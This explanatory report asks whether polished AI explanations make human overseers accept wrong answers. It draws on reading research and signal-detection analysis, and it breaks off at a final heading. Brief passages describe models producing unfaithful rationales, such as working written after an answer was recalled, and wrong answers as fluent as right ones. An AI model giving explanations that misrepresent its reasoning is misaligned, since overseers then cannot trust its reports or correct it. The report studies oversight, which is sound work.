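# Does fluent writing make people over-trust AI explanations? What reading research says about human oversight

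## What do people judge when they rate an AI explanation?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces and have some power to correct or reject it. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, most of this checking is reading. A model answers a question and explains its answer in ordinary prose, and a person decides from that text whether to accept the answer. This decision is an oversight judgement if someone then uses it to train the system, choose between systems or check a particular output.

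People can read a text easily without understanding it, and they are poor at noticing when this happens. Someone overseeing an AI may therefore judge its explanation with less understanding than they think they have.

### Four kinds of oversight judgement

In a preference rating, a person compares two or more responses to the same request and picks the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train the model to give responses people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, and they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The method is still in use. In its July 2026 account of the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the paid workers who help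 improve its models.

In accept-or-reject review, a person reads a single AI answer, usually with a rationale (a short text giving reasons for it), and decides whether the answer is right. Many rationales are post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after the answer exists. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this kind of review with high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose problems too hard for most participants to solve, so that participants would have to rely on the explanation.

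Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text written before the answer. People read it to check the answer and to find out how the model reached it. The second use assumes that the trace records the model's computation, but researchers dispute this.

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and can attack each other's arguments, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Palod and colleagues gave one of their groups a single text listing points for and against an answer. This differed from a debate because one model wrote both sides and neither side replied to the other.

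### Three things called fluency

Reading teachers, AI researchers and psychologists use the word "fluency" differently. For reading teachers, reading fluency is a reader's ability to read words accurately, quickly and with natural expression. AI researchers call a model's output fluent when its wording is well formed, smooth and well organised, whether or not the content is right. In this report, that quality is called polish. Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean a reader's feeling that something is easy to take in.

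People often confuse reading skill, polished writing and the feeling of ease because the three often occur together. A skilled reader will usually find a polished text easy to read. But a clear typeface or having met the same claim before can also make reading feel easy, and a skilled reader can struggle with a beautifully written page on an unfamiliar subject. None of the three is comprehension, which means having built a correct picture of what a text states and implies. Comprehension shows in what the reader can do afterwards.

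### A tank of water

Suppose someone asks an AI system, "A tank loses 20% of its water and then gains 20% of what is left. How does the final amount compare with the starting amount?"

If the tank starts with 100 litres, the loss leaves 80. Twenty per cent of 80 is 16, so the tank ends with 96. The starting amount doesn't matter, because multiplying by 0.8 and then by 1.2 is the same as multiplying by 0.96. More generally, losing a fraction *p* and then regaining the same fraction of the remainder leaves 1 − *p*² of the original.

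Readers may be tempted to answer, wrongly, that the tank is back where it started. A wrong rationale and a correct one follow, each in a polished version and a halting one.

| | Polished | Halting |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | The tank loses 20% of its water and then gains 20%. Because the gain matches the loss, the two changes cancel, and the tank is back where it started. | So the tank, it loses 20% of its water. Then 20% it gains. The gain, that matches the loss, so they cancel, the two changes. And the tank is, so, back where it started. |
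| **Correct** | Suppose the tank holds 100 litres. It loses 20%, which leaves 80. It then gains 20% of those 80 litres, which is 16, so it ends with 96 litres, less than it started with. | Say 100 litres, the tank holds. Loses 20%, so that leaves, 80. Then it gains 20%, but of those 80 litres, so, 16. So with 96 litres it ends, and that is less than, than it started with. |

The versions in each row make the same claims and differ only in how fluently they are written. If people accept the fluent wrong version more often than the halting one, the wording must be the cause. Differences between rows are harder to interpret because the correct rationale also contains more steps and more numbers.

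### What a single rating can mix up

When a reader gives the polished but wrong rationale a high mark, the mark might reflect any of four achievements, or a failure at one of them that the reader has not noticed.

Following the wording demands the least of readers. They take in each sentence and could repeat that the gain matches the loss and the changes cancel. Most adults could do this with either wrong version, though the halting one would take more effort.

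Understanding the argument takes more, though a reader can fully understand an argument that is bad. A reader who understands this one sees that its conclusion depends on the two percentages being shares of the same amount, and could predict what the same reasoning implies elsewhere. For instance, it implies that a full tank that loses half its water and then gains half of the remainder would end up full again, when it would actually end up 75% full.

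People can sometimes judge whether an AI's answer is correct without reading its explanation. Someone who works out that 20% of 80 is 16, for example, can reject any other answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one group of 25 saw only the AI's answers. When members of this group said they already knew the solution to a problem, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the reader understood the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot flawed reasoning.

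The last question is whether the explanation reports how the model worked, a property researchers call faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and note that an explanation can have either property without the other. The wrong rationale is faithful if the model really did cancel the two percentages. The correct rationale is unfaithful if the model recalled 96 from a similar puzzle in its training data and produced the litre-by-litre working afterwards. A reader could not tell from the table whether either of these had happened.

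People answer questions about an explanation's faithfulness even when they can't see the model's workings. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Responses were favourable 56.5% of the time for reasoning traces and 83% of the time for post-hoc rationales arguing that the answer was correct. But a different model had written those rationales, so their ratings can hardly have reflected access to the workings of the model that produced the answers.

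Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how the steps in a model's reasoning text depend on each other, separately from whether they understand the text. The study used simple arithmetic problems that educated adults can solve, so the wording and the mathematics should have given little trouble. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on when it produced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

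Instructions to raters can combine clarity and accuracy in a single score. OpenAI's instructions for evaluating its InstructGPT models, printed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gave "writing in clear language" as an example of helpfulness and put accuracy under truthfulness. Raters scored the overall quality of each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked the outputs against each other. Truthfulness generally took priority over helpfulness in these final evaluations, but helpfulness had come first when raters labelled the training data. Rewarding clear writing is sensible because users want it, but nobody can tell from an overall score of 6 how much of it was for the writing and how much was for accuracy.

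Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting such ratings into separate dimensions. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings.) He also observes that the wording of the question changes what a rater supplies. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks for evidence about a fact, whereas "which do you prefer?" does not necessarily ask for evidence. This seems right, but separate questions help only if raters can answer them separately. A reader who mistakes ease of reading for correctness will make the same mistake when rating accuracy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from cues in the task. Polished writing would be an obvious candidate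 for such a cue.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Accept-or-reject judgements have a major advantage over ratings, because a researcher who knows which answers are right can count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately. Let H be the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying oversight this way using signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes.

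In this theory, each answer gives the judge some impression of rightness. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, and those from right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge accepts every answer whose impression is above a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres.

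To get these from the counts, let z turn a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. With the midpoint at zero, the curve for right answers is centred at d′/2 and the curve for wrong answers at −d′/2. It follows that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives one formula, and adding them gives the other:

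d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.10, since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(40%) is −0.253. The judge's c is about −0.29, and the negative sign means the judge leans towards accepting answers. A judge who accepted 80% of both kinds would have a d′ of zero, even if the verdicts looked thoughtful.

Polished writing could in principle affect either number. If it only made this judge more willing to accept answers, moving c to −0.60 without changing d′, the judge would accept about 87% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. d′ would rise if clear writing helped the judge follow the argument and find the mistake.

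Overall accuracy can hide a change of this kind. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with AI recommendations and some without. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations had a lower c. They needed less evidence before reporting a theme. (A "hit" in that study was finding a real theme, so its c describes a leaning to report themes and not a leaning to accept the AI's answers.)

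### Why a higher trust score is not yet over-trust

Many studies simply ask people how much they trust the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, stresses that trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. Appropriate reliance also requires telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Because trust and reliance can differ, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured participants' error-flagging, agreement with the AI's verdict and stated trust separately.

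Even when trust is measured by behaviour, acceptance of right and wrong answers should be measured separately, because the same overall rate can reflect better or worse judgement. Suppose half of an AI system's answers are wrong. The judge described above, who accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, accepts 60% overall. A new style of explanation then raises overall acceptance to 66%. The judge may now accept 92% of right answers and still 40% of wrong ones, which is an improvement, with d′ at about 1.7. Or the judge may still accept 80% of right answers but now accept 52% of wrong ones, which lowers d′ to about 0.8.

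Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends partly on how many of the answers shown are wrong. For the original judge, false trust is 33% when half the answers are wrong but about 5% when only a tenth are, even though the judge hasn't changed. This is one reason they fixed the proportion at half.

People sometimes trust AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and fake-review detection, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In signal detection terms, those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, meaning that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards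 rejecting it. In the fake-review data, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate, so accepting more advice would have made them more accurate. The AI in these datasets mostly gave only a recommendation or a probability, and prose explanations might well have made people more inclined to accept its advice.

Over-trust means accepting wrong outputs more often than the evidence available to the reader warrants. If a system's polished answers were more often right, a reader who couldn't check the content would have some reason to accept them more readily. But fluency is a weak cue with language models because, as Palod and colleagues note, their false answers often match their true ones in tone and fluency. In the tank problem, fluency adds nothing, since anyone who can calculate 20% of 80 has all the evidence needed to judge the answer. A reader who rejects the wrong rationale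 when it is halting but accepts it when it is polished has over-trusted the polished version.

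## Can people read fluently without understanding?

Someone can read the wrong rationale about the tank aloud, smoothly and in a natural voice, and still miss that the two percentages are shares of different amounts. Reading researchers have studied fluent reading without understanding for decades, mostly in schoolchildren. Their theories explain how it can happen even to a skilled reader, and their surveys estimate how many children read this way. The theories are more useful than the surveys for thinking about people who check AI systems.

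### What practice frees

Automaticity theory describes what happens to attention as people learn to read. According to LaBerge and Samuels (1974), in *Toward a theory of automatic information processing in reading*, information from the page passes through several stages, involving memory for visual patterns, sounds and past events, before the reader arrives at a meaning. People have to learn each stage, and at first they get it right only by paying attention to it. With practice it becomes automatic, meaning they can do it while attending to something else.

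A beginner who has to work out "litres" letter by letter has little attention left for what the sentence says about the tank. An experienced reader recognises the word at a glance and can think about what the sentence means. But the theory implies only that the experienced reader has attention to spare. The reader may use it to check whether 20% of 80 equals 20% of 100, or may think about something else, like a parent who plans the next day while reading a bedtime story aloud.

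According to Charles Perfetti's closely related verbal efficiency theory (1985), quick, effortless word recognition leaves more mental capacity for working out what the sentences mean together, so slow word reading limits comprehension. Perfetti has since put more weight on how well readers know individual words, which he regards as a major source of differences in comprehension. Knight-Teague (2011), in *Screening English Learners with Oral Reading Fluency*, cites Nathan and Stanovich's related point that recognising a word brings its meaning to mind automatically only if the reader already knows that meaning well. For example, an adult can pronounce "eigenvalue" correctly without knowing what it means.

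Some experiments suggest that people don't simply have a fixed amount of attention to divide among tasks. Hirst and colleagues (1980), in *Dividing attention without alternation or automaticity*, trained two people to copy down dictated sentences while reading something else. Both evidently understood the dictation. They made fewer copying errors with real sentences than with random words, remembered the sentences better, and combined information from successive sentences. The researchers concluded that how many things a person can do at once depends more on skill than on any fixed limit on attention. So a person who does something easily, even alongside another task, may still understand it.

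Understanding words takes a skilled reader some effort, even if the process is "automatic". White and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge two words at once. People were more likely to be right about one word if they were wrong about the other, as expected if they could take in only one meaning at a time. They had no such trouble judging the colour of the text. It is still unclear how far this applies to ordinary reading, where the eyes move along a line.

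### Decoding times comprehension

Automaticity theory has little to say about how much a reader will understand once the words come easily. Gough and Tunmer (1986), in *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability*, proposed a formula for this, which researchers call the simple view of reading:

R = D × C

R is reading comprehension, D is decoding (the ability to turn print into words), and C is linguistic comprehension (the ability to understand language once one has the words). All three range from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Researchers usually test C by having people listen. Gough and Tunmer considered pronouncing invented words such as "stenk" the purest test of decoding, since nobody can know these words by sight.

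Because the formula multiplies decoding (D) by language comprehension (C), reading comprehension (R) requires both. Someone who can pronounce Italian without knowing the language has a C of zero, and therefore an R of zero. A typical five-year-old understands plenty of speech but has a D of zero, so R is again zero. If R were the average of the two, someone who could decode a language perfectly without understanding it would score 0.5 despite comprehending nothing they read.

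A child who scores 0.9 for decoding (D) and 0.3 for listening comprehension (C) has a reading comprehension score (R) of 0.27. Perfect decoding would raise R only to 0.30, while doubling C to 0.6 would raise it to 0.54. In general, any improvement in decoding adds C times that improvement to R, so practice at reading words helps least when listening comprehension is weakest. When D reaches 1, R equals C, which means the child understands a text as well by reading it as by hearing it read aloud.

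Gough and Tunmer checked this last prediction against data on 12 children with hyperlexia, a condition in which decoding is exceptionally good but comprehension is average or poor. The children were 8.2 years old on average. Their reading comprehension was about that of a typical child of 6.3, and their listening comprehension was about that of a typical child of 6.0. The match is close, but the sample is small.

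The formula also predicts that decoding and comprehension will be negatively related among poor readers, even though they are positively related in the population at large. If R is 0.3, a child with a D of 0.9 must have a C of about 0.33, and vice versa. Hoover and Gough (1990), in *The Simple View of Reading*, found this tendency in a study that followed 254 English-Spanish bilingual children in Texas through the early grades. This supports the formula less than it seems to, because adding D and C would predict the same tendency, since a low total also requires one to be low when the other is high.

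In the Texas data, adding the product of the two abilities to a weighted sum improved the prediction of reading comprehension, which is a better test of multiplication. Gough and Tunmer had conceded that in most earlier data sets the sum alone predicted comprehension so well that the product could not improve on it. The two formulas differ most when one ability is close to zero, and few schoolchildren have an ability that low.

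Later studies mostly support the broader claim that these two abilities account for reading comprehension. Nilsson, Danielsson and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Reading Comprehension in Adolescents with Intellectual Disabilities*, cite a study of Norwegian-speaking children in which the two abilities explained 96% of the variation in comprehension. But the simple view did not hold in their own sample of 136 Swedish adolescents with intellectual disabilities. Escobar, Espinoza and Balboa (2024), in *Relations Between Executive Functions and Reading Comprehension*, studied Chilean fourth graders without comprehension difficulties and found that working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) contributed to comprehension both directly and through vocabulary. That may matter for anyone reading a long reasoning trace, who has to remember early steps while judging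 later ones.

### How well does reading aloud predict comprehension?

Schools often measure reading fluency by having a child read a passage aloud for one minute and counting the words the child reads correctly. This measures accuracy and speed but not expression.

The scores predict comprehension. Knight-Teague describes a 2009 meta-analysis by Reschly and colleagues that combined 289 correlations between this kind of test and other reading tests in grades one to six. (A correlation is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.) The weighted average was 0.67, so differences in fluency statistically account for about 45% of the variation in the other scores. That is a lot for a one-minute test, but it leaves more than half unexplained. *Decoding and reading comprehension in English* (García and Cain, 2014) reports a similar correlation between decoding and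 comprehension, 0.74 across 110 studies after statistical corrections.

It is less clear whether the link weakens with age. Reschly and colleagues found no significant difference between grades, but most of the other evidence suggests a decline. In studies that Hoover and Gough reviewed, the correlation between decoding and reading comprehension fell from about 0.55 in the early grades to 0.45 later, while the correlation for linguistic comprehension rose from about 0.35 to 0.65. *Longitudinal Stability of Reading Difficulties* gives results for well over a thousand children in each of grades two and six. The correlations of three reading fluency tests with comprehension all fell, from 0.31 to 0.43 in grade two to 0.22 to 0.38 in grade six. In *Reading Fluency As a Predictor of School Outcomes across Grades 4–9*, a study of 489 pupils in Italy, reading speed had no significant correlation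 with comprehension. Italian spelling is very regular, so most pupils of that age can probably decode well.

The simple view also predicts a decline. As children learn to decode, D approaches 1 for nearly all of them, so the remaining differences in R have to come mostly from C. Texts also get harder, with more words and ideas that a child may never have met in conversation.

### Word callers

Teachers use the term "word caller" for a child who reads aloud well but understands little. If word callers were common, the one-minute test would miss many pupils who need help.

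Hamilton and Shinn (2003) tested whether teachers could correctly identify word callers. Third-grade teachers each named one child they thought read fluently without understanding and one classmate they thought read just as fluently and did understand, giving 33 children in each group. If the teachers were right, the two groups should have read aloud equally well and differed only in comprehension. But the supposed word callers read fewer words correctly per minute and also did worse on all three comprehension tests. Knight-Teague adds that only one of the 66 children might have fitted the description, and that child scored at the 30th percentile on one of the comprehension tests, which is too high to call a failure to understand.

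Hamilton and Shinn tested only children whom teachers had picked, so they could not estimate how common word callers are. Meisinger, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Myth and Reality of the Word Caller*, tested whole classes, with 868 children in grades two and three and a separate sample of 202 in grades three and five. The fluency and comprehension tests each had an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Under the main definition, a word caller scored at least 95 for fluency and below 85 for comprehension, so the child's fluency could be slightly below average.

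In grades two and three, between 0.4% and 2.3% of children met the researchers' definitions of word callers, children who read fluently but understand poorly. In the second sample, 2 of 110 third graders (1.82%) and 9 of 92 fifth graders (9.78%) met the main definition. The difference was statistically significant, but 9 children are weak evidence that a tenth of fifth graders are word callers. Only one child in this sample met a stricter definition, which required a fluency score of at least 110 and a comprehension score below 90.

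Some of the increase would happen even if word callers were not a distinct kind of reader. Meisinger and colleagues found that the correlation between fluency and comprehension fell from 0.72 to 0.51 as grade rose. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 2.5% of children would meet the main definition at a correlation of 0.72, and about 5% at 0.51, simply because the two scores don't match perfectly. The fifth-grade figure is still higher than 5%, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

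Teachers again named far too many children as word callers. In the second sample, 93.3% of the children they named did not meet the main definition. Meisinger, Bradley and colleagues (2010), in *Teachers' Perceptions of Word Callers and Related Literacy Concepts*, repeated the exercise with 408 second graders and their 31 teachers. Teachers named 24.8% of the children, whereas test scores identified 1.2%, and the scores supported only about one in a hundred of the teachers' choices. Part of the reason was that about a quarter of the teachers thought word callers read slowly or haltingly, the opposite of what researchers mean by the term.

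Knight-Teague partly defends the teachers. These studies asked them to name word callers and gave them no way to say that a child was simply a poor reader. Most of the children they named were struggling. The teachers saw that a child didn't understand but overestimated how well the child could read the words.

Other researchers have studied much the same children as "poor comprehenders", or children with a specific reading comprehension deficit. These studies often measure how accurately children read words, without requiring them to read quickly. *The interface between spoken and written language* describes one definition, which requires an accuracy score of at least 90, a comprehension score of 90 or less, and a gap of at least one standard deviation between the two. In a nationally representative sample of 1,324 children in the UK, 3.3% met this definition. Escobar and colleagues cite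 a range of 3% to 10%.

The figure depends heavily on the cutoff researchers use and whom they test. Escobar and colleagues found that 89 of 395 pupils (22.5%) had average fluency but comprehension more than one standard deviation below average. That share can't be typical, because on a bell curve only about 16% of children score that low in comprehension, whatever their fluency. The pupils came from state schools in Santiago that the researchers chose for convenience, and their comprehension was probably below the average that the test assumed.

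Poor comprehension is still much more common among children who decode poorly. *Differences in the Predictors of Reading Comprehension in First Graders* grouped children from poorer families by how well they read invented words, a test of decoding. Comprehension was poor in 54.8% of the weak decoders, 6.7% of the average ones and none of the good ones. Of the 18 average decoders with poor comprehension, 11 also had a weak vocabulary or trouble understanding speech, as the simple view would predict, but the other 7 had neither problem.

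Some children read fluently without understanding, but they are few in the early grades, when a child who reads well aloud usually understands. In *Investigating the Existence of Word Callers*, DeJournett (2017) found only a small number of them in the first four grades of a Tennessee school district.

### From children to AI raters

The people who rate AI explanations are mostly skilled adult readers, so for most of them decoding (D) is close to 1. Nearly all the variation in how well they understand an explanation must therefore come from the text and from what they know about its subject. Some adults do struggle with print. Braze et al. (2007), for example, studied people aged 16 to 24 whose reading ranged from a fifth-grade level to beyond high school.

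Gough and Tunmer meant C as a person's general ability, but for raters it makes more sense to let it vary by text. Suppose a rater with a D of 0.98 has a C of 0.95 for the explanation about the tank and 0.3 for a proof in a branch of mathematics the rater never studied. The rater's R is then 0.93 for the tank and 0.29 for the proof, about as low as the child's in the earlier example. The rater could read both aloud equally well. Listening to the proof wouldn't help, because the difficulty has nothing to do with print.

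Polished writing could affect C to some extent. Well-organised wording makes it easier to see how one sentence relates to the next, which helps readers who already have the necessary knowledge to use it, but it can't teach readers what they don't know. On a problem as hard as those Palod and colleagues chose, a reader may follow every sentence of a clear explanation and still be unable to picture what it describes.

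The most useful idea to carry over from automaticity theory is that people don't necessarily spend freed attention on meaning. This should hold for adults at least as much as for children, since adults have had far more practice. An easy text leaves a rater with attention to spare, but nothing in the text makes the rater check that the two percentages are shares of the same amount. (Whether raters notice that they have skipped such a step is a separate matter.)

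A small experiment fits this idea. In *The Effect of Font Size on Reading Comprehension* (Katzir, Hershko and Halamish, 2013), 45 second graders and 45 fifth graders read short passages, some in type 20% smaller than usual. Smaller type lowered the second graders' comprehension scores from 87% to 79%, but raised the fifth graders' from 81% to 91%. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that younger children still depend on the print, whereas older ones can handle the extra difficulty and respond by thinking harder. If so, the fifth graders weren't giving the normal-size text their full attention. The evidence is too thin to justify printing AI explanations in small type, because each score rests on four questions per child, and longer lines and tighter spacing made no significant difference to the fifth graders.

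The prevalence figures can't be applied to people rating AI explanations. Researchers chose passages to suit each grade and classified children by comparing them with others their age, but nobody matches an AI system's explanations to the rater in this way. A person who wouldn't count as a poor comprehender on a school test may understand almost nothing of an explanation about protein folding, and a poor comprehender may follow one about football well. The proportion of explanations that raters read smoothly without understanding could be well below 3% or well above 10%, depending on the task and the rater.

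We could make a mistake similar to the teachers' when judging people who rate AI answers. A rater who accepts a polished wrong answer may seem to have read the explanation fluently without understanding it, but may only have skimmed it.

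## Do readers notice when they have not understood?

Raters who notice that they haven't understood an explanation do little harm, because they can reread it, ask for help or decline to judge. Readers who don't notice are less likely to reread the text, according to *How sure am I?*, a study of schoolchildren. Psychologists use the word metacomprehension for readers' judgements of how well they have understood a text. They have measured the accuracy of these judgements since the 1980s, mostly in students, and have found it to be poor.

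### Predicted scores and real ones

*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes the usual experiment. People read several texts. Before taking a test on each one, they rate how well they have understood it or predict their score. The researcher then checks whether each person scored higher on the texts they had given higher ratings or predictions.

Suppose a reader gives these predictions for five short texts, each with a ten-question test:

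| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Tides | 9 | 5 |
| Vaccines | 8 | 7 |
| Inflation | 7 | 6 |
| Volcanoes | 7 | 3 |
| Locks | 6 | 5 |

Five texts make ten pairs. The most common statistic, the Goodman-Kruskal gamma correlation, leaves out any pair with a tie, which here means inflation and volcanoes (same prediction) and tides and locks (same score). In five of the other eight pairs, the reader put the two texts in the right order. For example, the reader expected to do better on vaccines than on inflation, and did. The reader got three pairs the wrong way round, by ranking tides above both vaccines and inflation, and volcanoes above locks. If C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order, then

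γ = (C − D)/(C + D) = (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25

Gamma is 1 when every pair is in the right order, 0 when the reader does no better than guessing, and −1 when every pair is in the wrong order. The share of untied pairs in the right order is (1 + γ)/2, which is 62.5% for this reader.

Gamma measures relative accuracy, the ability to tell well-understood texts from badly understood ones. It does not measure overconfidence. This reader predicted an average of 7.4 and scored an average of 5.2, so the predictions were 2.2 points too high on average. Lowering every prediction by two points would almost eliminate the overconfidence but leave gamma at 0.25. Another reader with the same scores who predicted exactly three points too many on every text would be more overconfident but have a gamma of 1.

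The distinction resembles the one between discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c), except that people are judging their own understanding instead of an AI system's answers. Students are usually overconfident about what they have read. But *Calibration Research* reports that studies of metacomprehension have found little or no relation between a person's relative accuracy and how close their predictions are to their actual scores.

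For oversight, poor relative accuracy is probably harder to fix than overconfidence. Someone who knows that a rater is overconfident can discount all of the rater's judgements by the same amount, but that won't show which explanations the rater misunderstood.

### Right about six times in ten

*How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) combined 94 studies containing 145 separate groups of learners. The average correlation between learners' predictions and their scores was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). Some studies used gamma and others an ordinary correlation. If 0.24 were a gamma, readers would put about 62% of untied pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

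Other summaries give similar figures. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* puts the usual average gamma between 0.25 and 0.27. *Judgments of Learning Following Retrieval Practice Produce Minimal Reactivity Effect on Learning* reports that a later, larger meta-analysis of 115 studies, covering more than 15,000 students, found accuracy barely better than chance. Some studies of children have found gammas of zero or lower.

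Part of this inaccuracy may come from the tests. A test with only a few questions gives a rough measure of comprehension, and even readers who know exactly what they have understood can't predict their lucky guesses. But accuracy rises a good deal when researchers change how people make their judgements, so imprecise tests can't be the whole explanation.

Expertise does not necessarily help readers notice what they have not understood. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both subjects and rate how confident they were that they could verify inferences from each text. The students judged well across subjects, so physics students knew they would do better on the physics texts than on the music ones. Within a subject, though, the more expert students were worse at telling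 which texts they had understood. They were probably judging by their knowledge of the subject rather than by how well they had understood each text.

General ability doesn't seem to help much either. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, which includes a meta-analysis with 2,406 participants, reports that better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember, partly because they remembered many items they had expected to forget. This is weaker evidence about raters, because remembering items is not the same as understanding texts, and because in some experiments weak readers judged their comprehension less accurately than strong readers did after a single reading. Still, hiring able people with relevant degrees doesn't guarantee that they will notice when they haven't understood an explanation.

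### Judging the wrong kind of memory

The leading explanation for this low accuracy starts from a theory of what readers retain. According to the psychologist Walter Kintsch (1998), a reader represents a text at several levels at once. The surface level is the exact wording. The textbase is the set of ideas the text states, regardless of wording. The situation model is a mental picture of what the text describes, which readers build by connecting the stated ideas to each other and to what they already know.

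A reader of the polished but wrong rationale about the tank may remember the phrase "the gain matches the loss", which is surface memory. The same reader may be able to report that, according to the text, the two changes cancel, which takes only a textbase. A reader with a good situation model imagines the water dropping to 80 litres and then rising by a fifth of that smaller amount, and finds the mistake because this doesn't fit the conclusion.

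People can't inspect their own understanding, so they infer it from cues. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, distinguish cues that have little to do with reading the particular text, such as interest in the topic or type size, from experiences during reading. Those experiences can also mislead. Recalling details shows that a reader has a good surface representation and textbase, but a test of understanding requires inferences, which depend on the situation model. When researchers have asked readers how they judged their understanding, most have mentioned how much they could remember or how familiar they were with the topic.

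Griffin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what readers expected. They told one group to expect test questions about specific details and another to expect questions that required inferences, and gave both groups sample questions on practice texts. They told a third group only that there would be tests. Everyone then took both kinds of test. In the third group and the group expecting questions about details, people's judgements predicted their memory scores better than their inference scores. In the group expecting inference questions, people's judgements predicted their inference scores better.

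So people who have no special instructions have some idea of how much of the text they will remember, but they mistake this for understanding.

### Contradictions in plain sight

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) put contradictions into texts and checked whether people who missed them still said they had understood. This let them examine how readers misjudge their understanding of a single text, which low correlations don't show.

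In an unpublished pilot study, 24 people read a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in visual perception. One sentence in a late passage contradicted an implication of the earlier text. Nearly all the readers missed it, and 92% were "fairly certain" or "very certain" that they had understood the passage. In a second pilot, the researchers warned readers that some versions of the text were hard to understand, so that nobody would be embarrassed to admit difficulty. This time 95% were at least fairly certain that they had understood, and in interviews afterwards none of these readers said they had noticed the contradiction and let it pass.

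The main experiment made the task much easier. The last two sentences of the text contradicted each other. The researchers told the 94 students to look for contradictions, showed them examples in a practice text and let them keep the page in front of them for as long as they liked. Students then rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Those who missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4 were counted as having an illusion of knowing.

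The researchers varied the length of the text and the grammar of the contradiction. One text reported that voters' preferences fluctuated a great deal. In one version, the next sentence offered an explanation for "this stability" in opinions. In the other, it ended by saying that confusion kept people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". The word "this" sends readers back to look for a stability that the text hasn't described. The other version presents the stability as new information, so readers have less reason to compare it with what came before.

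| | Contradiction worded as already known | Contradiction worded as new |
|---|---|---|
| **One paragraph** | 6% | 15% |
| **Three paragraphs** | 23% | 51% |

The percentages are the shares of students who had the illusion. Both differences were statistically significant, although students did not need the extra paragraphs to spot the contradiction.

Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had spotted the contradiction. Across the four conditions combined, they gave a confidence rating of 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they found it and in 68% of the cases where they missed it. With the longer texts and the "new" wording, the figures were 89% and 83%.

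The study used only three texts, and students also reported contradictions in the last two sentences of 15% to 19% of the control texts, which had none there. Some students who missed a real contradiction may have understood both sentences and charitably assumed the writer meant something consistent. But they had instructions to look for contradictions, so charity seems unlikely to explain half of the misses.

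Glenberg and colleagues suggested that readers don't continually check their understanding, but assume they understand until they notice a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a "this" that refers to nothing. This habit saves effort and is usually safe. The researchers worried that it fails most in subjects new to the reader, where there is the most to misunderstand.

If they are right, polish could make the problem worse. Rough writing sometimes trips readers up, and some of them will stop and think. The polished wrong rationale about the tank contains no hard words or loose references, and it presents "the two changes cancel" as a new conclusion. Nothing in the wording prompts a reader to go back and compare that conclusion with the earlier sentences. The 1982 experiment did not vary polish, so this is an extension of the theory rather than a finding.

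### When reading feels easy

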